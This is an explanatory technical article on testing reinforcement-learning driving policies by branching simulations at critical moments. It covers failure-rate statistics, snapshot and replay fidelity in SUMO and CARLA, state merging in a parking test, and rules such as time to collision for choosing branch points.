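# Branching simulations at critical moments to test reinforcement-learning driving policies

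## What is a branched driving simulation, and why is plain sampling not enough?

In a branched driving simulation, an evaluator copies a simulated drive at a chosen moment and continues it many times, changing something each time. Engineers use the technique mainly to test driving software against events that ordinary simulated driving hardly ever produces, such as a car merging far too close. This software is called a *driving policy*, a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations of the traffic to driving actions. The policy being evaluated is called the *policy under test*.

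### One cut-in, step by step

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulator, a formula scores each result with a number (the *reward*), and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's network to make actions with a high total reward more likely. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained such a policy on 1.6 billion km of driving in Gigaflow, their purpose-built simulator. They used no human driving data. The policy learned through self-play, meaning that one network drove every vehicle at once and so learned in traffic made up of copies of itself.

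Suppose this policy is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a highway when a car from the next lane merges 8 m ahead of it at 14 m/s. The *state* is everything the simulator needs to compute the next instant, including where each driver is heading. The policy receives only part of the state, called its *observation*. In Gigaflow, the observation includes the positions, speeds and sizes of the nearest vehicles but not their goals or accelerations, so the policy can't detect the merge until the other car starts to move across. At each time step (0.3 s in training), the policy picks one of twelve *actions*, each combining one of four rates of change for the acceleration along the road with one of three for the acceleration across it. It then receives a *reward*. Under the weights that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose for their safety test, a collision at 20 m/s subtracts 5 points, each step of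 braking harder than 3 m/s² subtracts 0.05, and reaching a goal adds 1. Training increases the expected value of the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, here 0.999, makes later rewards count slightly less. A second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate that sum from the current situation.

The 8 m gap closes at 6 m/s. To avoid contact without changing lanes, the policy must brake at 6²/(2 × 8) = 2.25 m/s², ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. Half a second later, the gap is 5 m and the required braking is 3.6 m/s². After one second, the required braking is 9 m/s², but Gigaflow's vehicles cannot brake harder than 5 m/s². The policy therefore has about three quarters of a second to start braking, in an *episode* (one simulated drive from its starting conditions to its end) that lasts up to six minutes in training. The recorded sequence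 of states and actions is the episode's *trajectory*.

The evaluator has to define what counts as a failure, and the training reward is a poor substitute for that definition. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller policies with an approach similar to Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in CARLA, a photorealistic driving simulator with standard test routes. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined from one policy, it had swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, because the training simulator drew that line only across the entering lane and did not penalize passing beside it. An evaluator who used low training reward to identify failures would have missed those violations.

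### What an incident rate refers to

In simulation, the finished Gigaflow policy drove on average more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. The simulated conditions were gentle, because all fifty vehicles on each map ran the same policy with its settings turned towards safety, and none could exceed 20 m/s. Each vehicle also received its own dimensions with a 10 cm margin added on every side. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared the result with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The two figures measure different things, since the human one comes from real roads and excludes crashes that weren't reported to police.

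Every failure rate presupposes a *reference distribution*, a probability model of the starting conditions and of the *disturbances*, meaning anything the evaluator can vary during an episode, such as other drivers' actions or sensor noise. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, write the target as

$$p = P_0\big(f(X) \le c\big),$$

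where $X$ is one draw of traffic and behaviour from the reference distribution $P_0$, $f$ is a safety measure such as the shortest time to collision during the episode, and $c$ is the danger threshold. They fitted $P_0$ to recorded highway traffic, and they concede that $p$ means something only so far as one can estimate $P_0$ from data.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark study of self-play policies, shows how much a collision rate depends on the traffic used in the test. One policy with a simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions among cars that were also trained by self-play. That result did not carry over to traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula, even after 100 billion training steps. Both results are valid for the traffic they were measured in, so a collision rate can't be interpreted without its reference distribution.

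### The price of counting

*Plain sampling*, or crude Monte Carlo, draws $N$ whole episodes from the reference distribution, counts the failures and divides by $N$. Each episode is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability $p$, so the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. What matters for a small $p$ is the error relative to $p$ itself:

$$\text{relative standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

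If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and we want a relative error of 10%, then $N$ = 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 0.01) = 999,900, so we need about a million episodes, which would contain about a hundred failures. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, use the same failure probability to motivate their method and point out that 100 simulations would probably show no failure (the chance of none is 99%). Even 10,000 episodes, which contain one failure on average, contain none 37% of the time.

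An evaluator may ask only for an upper bound on $p$, the probability of failure per episode. If $N$ episodes pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures, $(1-p)^N = 0.05$. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 episodes without a failure, far fewer than a million. If one failure occurs, the same bound requires about 47,000 episodes in total. Even a policy whose failure probability is a tenth of the bound has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 episodes. If the developers retrain the policy in response, the evaluator has to start the count again, because the old episodes tested a different policy.

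A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 episodes is not especially demanding. With 30-second episodes at 20 m/s, it means one failure every 6,000 km. Gigaflow's figure works out to one incident per 920,000 ten-minute episodes for each vehicle. Estimating that rate to within 10% takes a hundred incidents, or 1,750 years of driving.

Gigaflow could probably simulate that much driving in about eight days. During training, it simulated 42 years of driving per hour on one eight-GPU machine. The safety test used shorter time steps, so the same number of steps per hour would cover about 9 years of driving. But Gigaflow reduces the world to boxes and lanes. Sisask and colleagues note that CARLA models the environment in detail and is slow by comparison. At real-time speed, a million 30-second episodes would take one machine 347 days. Using more machines would shorten the wait but not lower the total cost.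 Plain sampling requires no guess about where the danger lies, so it is the better choice when there is enough computing power for it. Branching is useful when the simulator is too slow, or failures are too rare, for plain sampling to be practical.

### Four choices that define a branched test

Most of those million episodes are uneventful, and even in a dangerous one, most of the computing goes into simulating the minutes before anything happens. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran a small experiment that suggests a remedy. They ran one scene twice with a scripted neighbouring vehicle. In the first run it kept its course, and in the second it cut in and the policy changed lanes to avoid it. Branching also runs the same scene in different ways, but it starts from the middle of an episode, at a *branch point*, and allows as many continuations as the evaluator wants. Four choices determine what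 such a test measures.

The evaluator usually saves a *snapshot*, a copy of everything needed to resume: the simulator state, any memory inside the policy, and the state of the random-number generator. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores the simulator state together with the memory and reward settings of every vehicle, but it does so to improve a self-play policy through further training, not to evaluate one. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset for training models that predict the consequences of driving actions, was built by replaying each route from the start up to the branch point instead of saving a snapshot.

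A run can branch too early or too late. In the cut-in, branching ten seconds before the merge wastes computation on uneventful driving, and by one second after the merge, no continuation can end well. Innes and Ramamoorthy branch a run at the first time step where it crosses a danger threshold, which requires a *score function* to measure how close a partial run is to failure. Wei and colleagues work backwards from a failure, using the critic's estimates to find an earlier state to retry from.

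The third choice is what to change after copying the simulation. Innes and Ramamoorthy redraw the perception system's errors, and the car then drives on under its own controller. That controller uses model-predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at each step, instead of reinforcement learning. The copying works the same way with either.

The last choice, the weighting, is the easiest to forget. Suppose that 1 in 100 episodes contains a close cut-in and 1 in 100 cut-ins ends in a collision, so that 1 in 10,000 episodes ends in such a collision. The evaluator runs 10,000 episodes, takes a snapshot at each of the 100 or so cut-ins, and runs 100 continuations from each. About 100 of these 10,000 continuations end in a collision. This raw failure fraction of 1 in 100 is a hundred times too high, because every continuation starts from a cut-in but only 1 in 100 episodes contains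 one. Giving each continuation a *weight* of 1/100 corrects the estimate. Plain sampling would need about a million episodes to produce as many collisions, so branching requires far less simulation. The advantage is smaller than the collision count suggests, though, because continuations from the same snapshot share a past and are not independent. The estimate also covers only cut-ins. A slow drift off the road is another *failure mode*, or way of failing, and may never pass through these branch points.

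Multilevel splitting, which Innes and Ramamoorthy use, extends this arithmetic to a series of danger thresholds. Importance sampling also uses weights, but it changes the probabilities of the disturbances instead of copying runs.

### Varying the world and forcing the action

In the cut-in, an evaluator can change the other car's speed or add noise to the sensor reading of the gap, then let the policy respond. Each continuation is then something the tested policy would do in a situation the reference distribution allows, and it counts towards the failure rate when weighted correctly.

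The evaluator can also test how well the policy recovers from a mistake by overriding its controls, for example by holding the brakes off for half a second before returning control. Suppose 40% of these continuations end in a collision. This is the probability of a collision given a half-second delay, so finding the delay's contribution to the failure rate requires multiplying it by how often the policy delays like that on its own. If it does so in one episode out of 100,000, the delay adds 4 failures per million episodes, and if it never does, the delay adds none. Even then, the result can still be useful because it shows how much margin is left after a mistake.

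If a policy chooses its actions at random, an evaluator can change an action without forcing it. Gigaflow's network, for example, outputs a probability for each of its twelve actions. An evaluator who redraws the action from those probabilities is still sampling the policy's own behaviour, and forces an action only by picking one regardless of the probabilities.

What controls the car after the forced action also matters. *BranchDrive* overrides steering, throttle and brake with a set of fixed alternatives, then uses an expert program with access to hidden simulator data to bring the car back under control. This produces examples of an action's consequences, but it cannot show whether another policy, with ordinary observations, would have recovered. Wei and colleagues instead let the same network retry a failed task in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the surrounding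 cars react. If the aggressive retry succeeds, the situation was recoverable and is therefore useful for training. The policy's failure rate in its deployed style stays the same until the network is retrained.

### Finding, estimating and covering

People run branched tests for different purposes, which require different evidence. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates falsification, the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. It places the search for the *most likely* failure between the two. Some evaluators also aim for *coverage*, the share of a stated set of states, actions or situations that the tests have visited.

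Finding a failure shows that the policy can fail, but not how often it will. The search can use any disturbances, so the failure may depend on a series of coincidences that would never happen on a real road. Five hundred collisions from one search may all be repeats of the same cut-in. The probability of the most likely failure doesn't give the overall failure rate either, because many less likely failures can have a higher combined probability.

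Plain sampling can estimate the failure rate well and still miss whole failure modes. The million episodes above yield about a hundred failures. A mode responsible for one failure in 200 has about a 60% chance of being absent from that sample. Its absence would barely change the estimated rate, but it would leave an engineer with an incomplete list of things to repair.

Coverage is limited evidence that a driving policy is safe. An evaluator might divide cut-ins into cells by gap and closing speed, test each cell once, and report 100% coverage. If the policy crashes in 1 of every 100 cut-ins within some cell, a single test has a 99% chance of missing the problem. The coverage percentage also doesn't measure how often real traffic enters that cell.

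One set of runs can serve two of these purposes. O'Kelly and colleagues tested an end-to-end deep-learning policy on a simulated highway. They used their altered traffic distribution both to estimate the probability of dangerous events and to rank the dangerous scenarios by how likely they were under the reference distribution. They could do both because they knew how probable each scenario was under each distribution. If a search records only its crashes and not these probabilities, a crash rate cannot be estimated from its results.

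## How is a driving episode copied in mid-run, and how exact is the copy?

To run a hundred continuations of the cut-in, an evaluator must start each one from the same 8 m gap. The evaluator can take a snapshot of the simulation as the other car starts to merge and restore it before each continuation. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep only the settings and the *seed*, the number from which a simulator generates its random draws, and rerun the episode from the start, changing nothing until the branch point. Adaptive stress testing, a method of searching for failures, relies on the same control over seeds.

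A simulator computes each state from the one before:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, \omega_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the policy's action and $\omega_t$ stands for the random draws at step $t$. Restoring a snapshot supplies $s_t$ directly, so it goes wrong when the snapshot leaves out part of $s_t$. A replay recomputes $s_t$ from the start. It needs no list of things to save, but it arrives at the same $s_t$ only if the simulator is *deterministic*, meaning that $F$ returns an identical result whenever it receives identical inputs. A tiny difference at step 10 can grow into a large one by step 1,000.

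Replaying also requires more simulation. Suppose the branch point comes a minute into the drive and each of the hundred continuations lasts 10 seconds. With a snapshot, the simulator runs 60 + 100 × 10 = 1,060 seconds of driving. With replays, it runs 100 × 70 = 7,000 seconds, and the difference grows if the branch point comes later.

Snapshots avoid rerunning shared beginnings, but they don't reduce the number of combinations to test when a drive has several branch points. Intel's patent *Methods, systems, and devices for efficient computation of simulation runs* describes a drive with three events in a row (a pedestrian, a child, and another car). It gives a 3,311-fold reduction in computation if each event has 50 variants, ignoring the overhead of saving states. This figure is far too high for a test that runs all 125,000 combinations. If loading the scene and running the three events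 count as four equal segments, running every combination from the start takes 500,000 segments. The patent's figure implies that snapshots reduce this to 151 segments, one for loading and 50 for each event. But the simulator has to run the second event from each of the 50 states in which the first can end, and the third from each of the resulting 2,500. That takes 1 + 50 + 2,500 + 125,000 = 127,551 segments, so the reduction is only about 3.9-fold.

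### What a snapshot has to hold

The evaluator first has to copy the physical state, including velocities as well as positions. If the merging car is restored in the right place but at a standstill, the gap closes at 20 m/s instead of 6 m/s. The braking needed to avoid contact then rises from 2.25 to 25 m/s², and every continuation ends in a crash caused by the faulty copy.

An incomplete copy of the traffic controllers, the programs that drive the other cars, can make the danger disappear. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, can save and load its state, but its *SaveAndLoad* page lists several gaps. The saved file leaves out the internal state of the lane-change model and any internal state of the car-following model. If a car's decision to merge is stored only there, the restored car may stay in its lane. The file also leaves out vehicles that have not yet departed, so unless the evaluator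 also loads the original input files, the road will be emptier than it should be later in the episode.

The policy's memory and its buffer of recent observations are usually stored outside the simulator, so the evaluator has to save them separately. For example, a policy might estimate the speed of other cars from its last four camera images, taken 0.3 s apart. If the buffer is empty after restoring, it takes 0.9 s to refill, and by then it is too late to start braking for the cut-in. The policy may therefore crash in the copy when it would have braked in time in the original episode.

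Reconnecting a policy to a restored simulator can introduce errors. In *Identical env states*, a reply on the SUMO mailing list, SUMO developer Jakob (2023) explains that a saved state holds positions at the beginning of a time step, whereas all other outputs hold them at the end. With steps of 0.1 s, mixing the two misplaces a car travelling at 20 m/s by 2 m. Loading a state also clears all subscriptions, the standing requests through which an outside program receives values at each step, so the evaluator has to renew them before the policy continues driving.

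By default, SUMO does not save the state of its random-number generators, so a reloaded run behaves differently from the original. An option adds this state to the file, making it about 500 kB larger, but a file saved this way on Windows won't load on Linux, or the reverse. *Teleporting car after loading a saved state* (Erdmann and Abdullah, 2020) describes an example. Abdullah, a SUMO user, had a test network with only two cars, which drove through it without trouble. When he saved the run halfway and restarted it, the cars got stuck at the nearest intersection, even with a green light and no oncoming traffic, until SUMO moved them to the next stretch of road. Erdmann, a developer, traced the divergence to the missing random-number state and to the restart, which did not set the original run's step length of 0.5 s. Someone who had not seen the uninterrupted run could easily have mistaken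 the jam for a property of the traffic.

An exact copy of the random-number state is also a problem for branching. If the evaluator restores the copy a hundred times and changes nothing else, a deterministic simulator produces the same continuation each time, and the collision rate is either 0 or 100%. A SUMO user loaded a saved state with a new seed, but the seed had no effect because the restored generators overrode it. Jakob (2021), replying from the developers' side, advised him to delete the random-number entries from the state file before loading it with a seed.

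The evaluator therefore needs both versions. To check the copy, the evaluator saves the full state at some step, including the random-number state, and lets the original run finish. The evaluator then restores everything, runs the simulation again, and compares the two trajectories. If they differ, the snapshot is missing something or the simulator is not deterministic. Once they match, the evaluator can give each continuation a fresh seed.

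Copying the entire running program avoids having to list its parts. The Intel patent names three methods: a virtual machine, a container, and an operating-system fork, which duplicates a running process along with its memory. SUMO's documentation recommends a virtual machine for versions too old to save states, and reports no significant slowdown in tests when the machine had enough resources. A virtual machine should also capture the lane-change state that SUMO's own file omits. A fork copies only one process, so the evaluator has to copy the policy separately if it runs in another process or on a graphics card.

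### How repeatable is CARLA?

CARLA's closest documented counterpart to SUMO's saved state is a recorder. According to CARLA's *Recorder* page, it logs traffic light changes and the position and orientation of every vehicle and pedestrian. It can also log velocities, light timings and physics settings at the user's request. Playback can start at any recorded second, and CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019) recommended it for resuming a simulation around interesting traffic situations.

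Replaying a CARLA log falls well short of restoring a snapshot. When playback ends, CARLA switches the vehicles to autopilot and the pedestrians stop. The log doesn't record what the other drivers' controllers were about to do, so a car in the middle of a merge continues under an autopilot that has no record of the merge. Leaving the playback running doesn't help either, because the CARLA source code turns off physics and autopilot for replayed vehicles. The user can exempt the tested car, which can then drive freely, but the other cars follow their recorded tracks and will not brake for it.

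Anyone who wants reactive traffic from CARLA's own tools has to replay with a seed, but the default settings can make the replay differ from the original run. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* page explains that the simulator normally runs as fast as it can without waiting for the program that controls the car. If the policy takes a few milliseconds longer to compute an action, that action arrives in a slightly different world. In *synchronous mode*, the simulator waits for a signal before each step. CARLA (2020) added a deterministic mode for the Traffic Manager, the module that drives the other cars. With a given seed, this mode produces the same output in every run if conditions are the same and both the world and the Traffic Manager are synchronous. A later entry in CARLA's *Releases* reports a fix for a bug that had made the Traffic Manager non-deterministic in one of its modes, so any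 claim about repeatability should include the version number.

CARLA runs on a game engine, and game engines are seldom deterministic. *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2022) reports deviations of up to 59 cm between the paths of repeated CARLA runs that should have been identical. The deviations stayed within 1 cm only when the computer was at 75% load or less and the run stopped at the first collision. Whether 59 cm matters depends on the moment. With 8 m left in the cut-in, losing 59 cm raises the required braking from 2.25 to 2.43 m/s², which is harmless. With 4 m left, it raises the required braking from 4.5 to 5.3 m/s², more than the car's maximum of 5 m/s². Filling every processor core with parallel replays saves time, but it puts the computer in the load range where repeatability was worst.

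### Branching every second: a parking test

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems against Sensor and Actuator Error Combinations* (2014), Minnerup and Knoll combined snapshots with a second idea for handling the number of error combinations. They tested a conventional planner and path-following controller, without reinforcement learning. They searched for collisions and did not try to estimate how often one would occur.

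In the main scenario, a car reverses into a passage between walls 3.2 m apart. The supplier of the positioning system had specified that the estimated position might be off by 0.1 m and might jump at any instant. If the estimate is too far to the left, the controller steers right to compensate. The question was whether some sequence of jumps could make the controller steer the car into a wall.

If the error can take three values each second (none, left or right), a 23-second manoeuvre has 3²³, or about 94 billion, possible error sequences. Driving each one from the start would take about two trillion simulated seconds. Snapshots alone would reduce that to about 140 billion, which is still impractical.

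Minnerup and Knoll therefore also merged similar states. Their test program keeps a queue of snapshots. It restores the first one, applies one of the errors, and simulates one second while checking continually for a collision. Then it saves the result and compares it with the snapshots waiting in the queue. The comparison uses a grid over the car's position and heading, with cells of 0.1 m by 0.1 m by 0.02 radians (a little over one degree). If a waiting snapshot falls in the same cell, the program drops the new state; otherwise it adds the new state to the queue. Because a working controller keeps bringing the car back to its path, the states stay in a narrow corridor, and the number of occupied cells grows roughly in proportion to the length of the drive.

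The search took 4,414 one-second segments, which an ordinary PC ran in 173 seconds. With merging but no saved states, every segment would have needed a fresh run from the start, for a total of more than 50,000 simulated seconds. Minnerup and Knoll estimate that without merging either, the total would have exceeded a trillion. Merging accounted for most of the reduction, and saved states reduced the simulated time by a further factor of about eleven. Saving and loading took roughly 7% of the computing time, or about 3 milliseconds per segment. This was measured in a simulation that rendered no camera images, and a more complex simulator would have more to store.

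The search found a collision at state 1,572. The position estimate was first 0.1 m too far left, so the car steered right. Then the estimate jumped to 0.1 m too far right, and the correction turned the car enough to hit the right-hand wall. A constant error in either direction would not have caused the collision. In a variant with a small obstacle, the collision required a sequence that a test engineer would be unlikely to write by hand: four seconds without any error, then several seconds of error to the left, then an error to the right.

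### What merging throws away

The simulator can reproduce every collision found in this test. Each state the program kept came from an actual snapshot, so an unbroken chain of segments leads from the start to the wall. Merging states can still hide a collision, because the state it drops may be the one that would have touched the wall. Two states in the same cell may be almost 10 cm apart, as much as the positioning error under test, and a difference in heading of 0.02 radians adds another 10 cm over 5 m of driving. If a search like this finds no collision, the system has passed only at the resolution of the grid.

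The grid also ignores everything except position and heading. This was enough for Minnerup and Knoll because the errors did not affect the car's speed and the planner did not replan during the manoeuvre, but they note that other scenarios may need more variables. A reinforcement-learning policy with memory would be harder to handle. Two cars in the same place may act differently if their memories differ, so the comparison should include memory. But if the memory consists of hundreds of numbers, two states will hardly ever share a cell, and the number of combinations will again multiply.

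Another reason Minnerup and Knoll's program can't give a failure rate is that when two paths end in the same cell, it keeps one and ignores the probability of the other. Suppose that each second brings no error with probability 0.98, or a jump left or right with probability 0.01 each. Two seconds without an error have a probability of 0.9604, and a jump left followed by a jump right has a probability of 0.0001. If both paths end in the same cell and the program keeps the second, it continues from a snapshot that represents one drive in 10,000, although the cell as a whole represents 96% of drives. Adding the dropped path's probability to that of the surviving path would correct this, but the result would still be approximate because states in one cell don't have identical futures. The program had no probabilities to add, since it applied each error once regardless of how likely it was.

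Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, measured the effect of leaving branches unweighted when training a language model, not when testing a driving policy. They used samples that branch from shared beginnings to estimate the direction in which training should adjust the network. When every branch counted equally, the relative bias of the estimate was 0.13 with no extra continuations and 0.49 with 15. When each branch was weighted, the bias stayed between 0.12 and 0.13. Their weights must add up to one wherever the run splits and must not depend on how the branches turn out. Dropping a state because of where it landed breaks this rule, since its share of the probability is lost.

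### Replaying whole routes: BranchDrive

*BranchDrive*, the dataset for training prediction models, creates its branches by replay. An expert program first drives a complete CARLA route. The team then picks a branch point just before the expert makes a safety-relevant manoeuvre, and replays the route from the beginning once for each of twelve interventions, keeping the map, scenario, Traffic Manager seed and synchronous settings the same. The interventions are accelerating straight ahead, braking, steering left and steering right, each at three strengths. Each lasts 50 steps of 0.05 s, or 2.5 seconds, after which the expert takes over again. Each branch point therefore has thirteen futures, including the expert's original drive, and the team calls this set a branch group.

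The team made 24,116 attempts and then checked them in several stages:

| Requirement | Groups left |
|---|---|
| Branch group identified | 2,467 |
| All thirteen futures present | 1,751 |
| Controls applied exactly as specified | 649 |
| All required recordings present | 634 |
| Replays close enough to the original drive | 606 |

CARLA's randomness accounts for little of this loss. Replay differences removed only 28 groups at the end. The biggest loss, 1,102 groups, came from interventions that did not match their specification. In some of the newer acceleration runs, for instance, the expert was still steering when the protocol called for zero steering.

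The tolerances for that last check came from 442 training groups. For each variable, such as position, heading or speed, the team took the largest difference between the original drive and its twelve replays in each group, and set the tolerance at the 99th percentile of those differences. The tolerance therefore reflects how far replays in this collection usually drifted, so a one-metre drift would have passed if all the replays had drifted that far. On the held-out test groups, 1,078 of 1,140 replays (94.56%) were within tolerance, short of the 98% target the team had set beforehand. Counted by group, 87 of 95 (91.58%) passed, above the 90% target.

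Those two percentages imply that the failures must have clustered in a few groups. If replays failed independently at that rate, and a group needed all twelve to pass, only about half of the groups would have survived. Some scenes may be unstable, so that small differences grow quickly. Or the original drive may have been unusual, in which case all twelve replays would differ from it. Driving the original route several times without any intervention would have distinguished between these explanations, but the team did not do this.

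The same gap is one reason why *BranchDrive* makes no claim to exact causal effects. The difference between a braking run and the original drive has two parts:

$$\text{measured difference} = \text{effect of braking} + \text{difference between replays}.$$

The second part is unknown without repeated drives. It includes any differences at the branch point, since the team did not restore the traffic controllers' internal state, the sensor queues or the random-number generators. It also includes any later divergence, which cannot be detected by checking the history before the branch. In one experiment, a model that chose among the thirteen actions came on average 3.3 cm closer to other road users than the expert did, and the team could not tell whether this difference was more than noise.

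The team also trained classifiers to predict, from the driving before the branch, which of the thirteen futures would follow. Systematic differences between the replays for different interventions could have raised the classifiers' accuracy above chance. Their accuracy was between 7.7% and 8.0%, compared with 7.7% for random guessing. When the team planted artificial clues in the data, the classifiers detected them at least 96% of the time. The replay differences therefore look like noise unrelated to the intervention. Such noise tends to average out over many groups, but it still makes any single comparison unreliable.

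### Can discarding failed replays bias the sample?

This can happen if the replays that fail come from more dangerous scenes than the ones that succeed. That is plausible, because a car 20 cm out of place changes nothing on an empty road but can change who yields to whom in dense traffic, after which the two runs diverge. The clustering in BranchDrive fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Suppose an evaluator used the same procedure to estimate how often a branch point leads to a collision. If 6 of the 606 surviving groups contained a collision, the estimated rate would be 1.0%. If 14 of the 28 discarded groups also contained one, the true rate would be 20 in 634, or 3.2%, and discarding 4% of the groups would have hidden 14 of the 20 that contained a collision.

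The earlier losses are larger and harder to judge. The attempts covered 38 types of scenario, but the final groups cover only nine. Averages over those nine may not hold for the other 29, even though a mistake in the steering script seems unrelated to danger. Because the dataset is meant for training and comparing prediction models, this mainly limits where those models can be trusted. It would be a serious flaw in an estimate of a failure rate, because the discarded scenarios are part of the reference distribution.

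An evaluator can limit the harm from discarding groups by keeping records of them. Most still have their original drive, so the evaluator can compare their traffic density or smallest gaps with those of the groups that were kept. The evaluator can also report the rate twice, counting every discarded replay group first as safe and then as a collision. In the example above, the two rates are 0.9% and 5.4%.

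## Which moments are worth branching from?

In the cut-in, the best branch points are within a second or two of the merge. An evaluator who has watched the episode can pick one by hand, but a test with thousands of episodes needs a rule that a program can apply. Some rules choose branch points by time or by traffic events. Others use a measure of how close a collision is, the policy's own estimates, or a separate model trained to recognise danger.

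### Fixed intervals and named events

Minnerup and Knoll's parking test branched at every second of the manoeuvre. Branching at a fixed interval doesn't require predicting which moments are dangerous, so a wrong prediction can't cause the test to miss one. But running 100 ten-second continuations from every second of a six-minute episode takes 100 hours of simulated driving, most of it uneventful.

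An evaluator can instead branch at a named event, for example whenever a car crosses the lane line less than 10 m ahead. *BranchDrive* does this, branching just before an expert driver's safety-relevant manoeuvres. The results are easy to interpret because they can be reported as, for example, collisions per close cut-in. But someone has to name the event in advance, and a scripted event may not happen. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, describe a left-turn test in which the oncoming car follows a fixed schedule. If the tested policy approaches the junction more slowly than the script's author expected, the oncoming car has already passed and the intended encounter doesn't happen.

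One program checks at every step whether the planned encounter can still happen. If it can't, the program changes another car's speed or route, or gives that car's role to a different car. The tests in CARLA used two rule-based drivers, one assertive and one conservative. A scripting tool produced the planned cut-in in front of them in one of three runs on average, and the new program produced it in all three.

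Rong and colleagues also score separately whether the event occurred and whether the policy failed. Suppose 100 scripted runs produce 40 cut-ins and 4 collisions. The policy crashed in 10% of the cut-ins, but dividing by all the runs gives 4%, and by that measure a policy that missed every encounter would get a perfect score. Estimating a failure rate is also difficult because their program steers traffic towards the tested car, which makes cut-ins more frequent, and possibly more severe, than the reference distribution implies.

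### Time to collision

Danger measures don't require anyone to name an event. The most common is *time to collision*, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and course. For two cars in one lane,

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}.$$

In the cut-in, the gap is 8 m and the closing speed is 6 m/s, so the time to collision is 1.33 s. Half a second later it is 0.83 s. An evaluator might take a snapshot at the first time step when the time to collision is below 1.5 s.

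Situations with the same time to collision can require very different amounts of braking. The braking needed to avoid contact equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision, which gives 2.25 m/s² for the cut-in. If the policy, still driving at 20 m/s, is instead 20 m behind a car moving at 5 m/s, the time to collision is again 1.33 s, but the required braking is 5.6 m/s², more than the 5 m/s² limit of Gigaflow's vehicles. Unless the policy can change lanes, every continuation from that branch point ends in a crash.

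Time to collision is undefined when no vehicle is closing in on another. *BranchDrive* left the value blank for the 115 of its 7,878 trajectories where this was the case, because a large number would have looked like evidence of safety. A car following another at 20 m/s with a 3 m gap has no time to collision as long as their speeds match. But if the car in front brakes to a stop and the follower brakes equally hard 0.3 s later, the follower needs a 6 m gap to avoid a collision.

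The threshold can also trigger too late. Before the other car starts to merge, it is in a different lane, so there is no collision course to measure. Once it has merged, little time is left to brake, and the evaluator can no longer vary how the merge begins. A practical solution is to save snapshots at regular intervals and, when the threshold triggers, branch from one saved a few seconds earlier.

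A danger measure can also come from the policy's actual performance. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) estimates how safe a state is for the current policy from how long an episode lasts after starting there. It uses this estimate to choose starting states for training, not for evaluation. Unlike time to collision, this measure takes the policy's skill into account, but it requires running the episodes first. It also suits only tasks in which success doesn't end an episode early.

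### The value-gap rule

A policy trained by reinforcement learning often comes with estimates that need no extra runs. Many training methods learn an *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the expected sum of discounted rewards if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if

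$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. In such a state, acting at random would be much worse than choosing the best action. On an empty highway, it makes little difference whether a car speeds up or slows down slightly, but if the car in front slams on its brakes, only braking will do. Huang and colleagues wanted to show people a policy's critical states so that they could judge whether to trust it. They were not searching for failures.

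The table applies the rule to four situations with invented values.

| Situation | Left | Right | Keep speed | Accelerate | Brake | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| Cut-in, still time to brake | −4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | 8 | 10 |
| Boxed in at a safe distance | −5 | −5 | 9 | −1 | 7 | 8 |
| Crash unavoidable | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −4.5 | 0.4 |

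With a threshold of 3, the rule flags the cut-in and the boxed-in car. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, point out that the rule is wrong in two ways if the aim is to find danger. The boxed-in car has neighbours on both sides and another car at a safe distance ahead. Keeping its speed is clearly the best action because most alternatives lead to a collision, so the gap is large although nothing is going wrong. When a crash is unavoidable, all actions have similarly low values, so the gap is almost zero even though the danger is greatest.

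How much these errors matter depends on the use. Du and Driggs-Campbell wanted to reward a search for dangerous driving, and both errors do harm in that use. When choosing a branch point, it is right to skip the hopeless state, because that state comes too late. The boxed-in state is worth branching from if the continuations force a wrong action or corrupt the observations. Otherwise, the policy will probably just keep its speed in every continuation.

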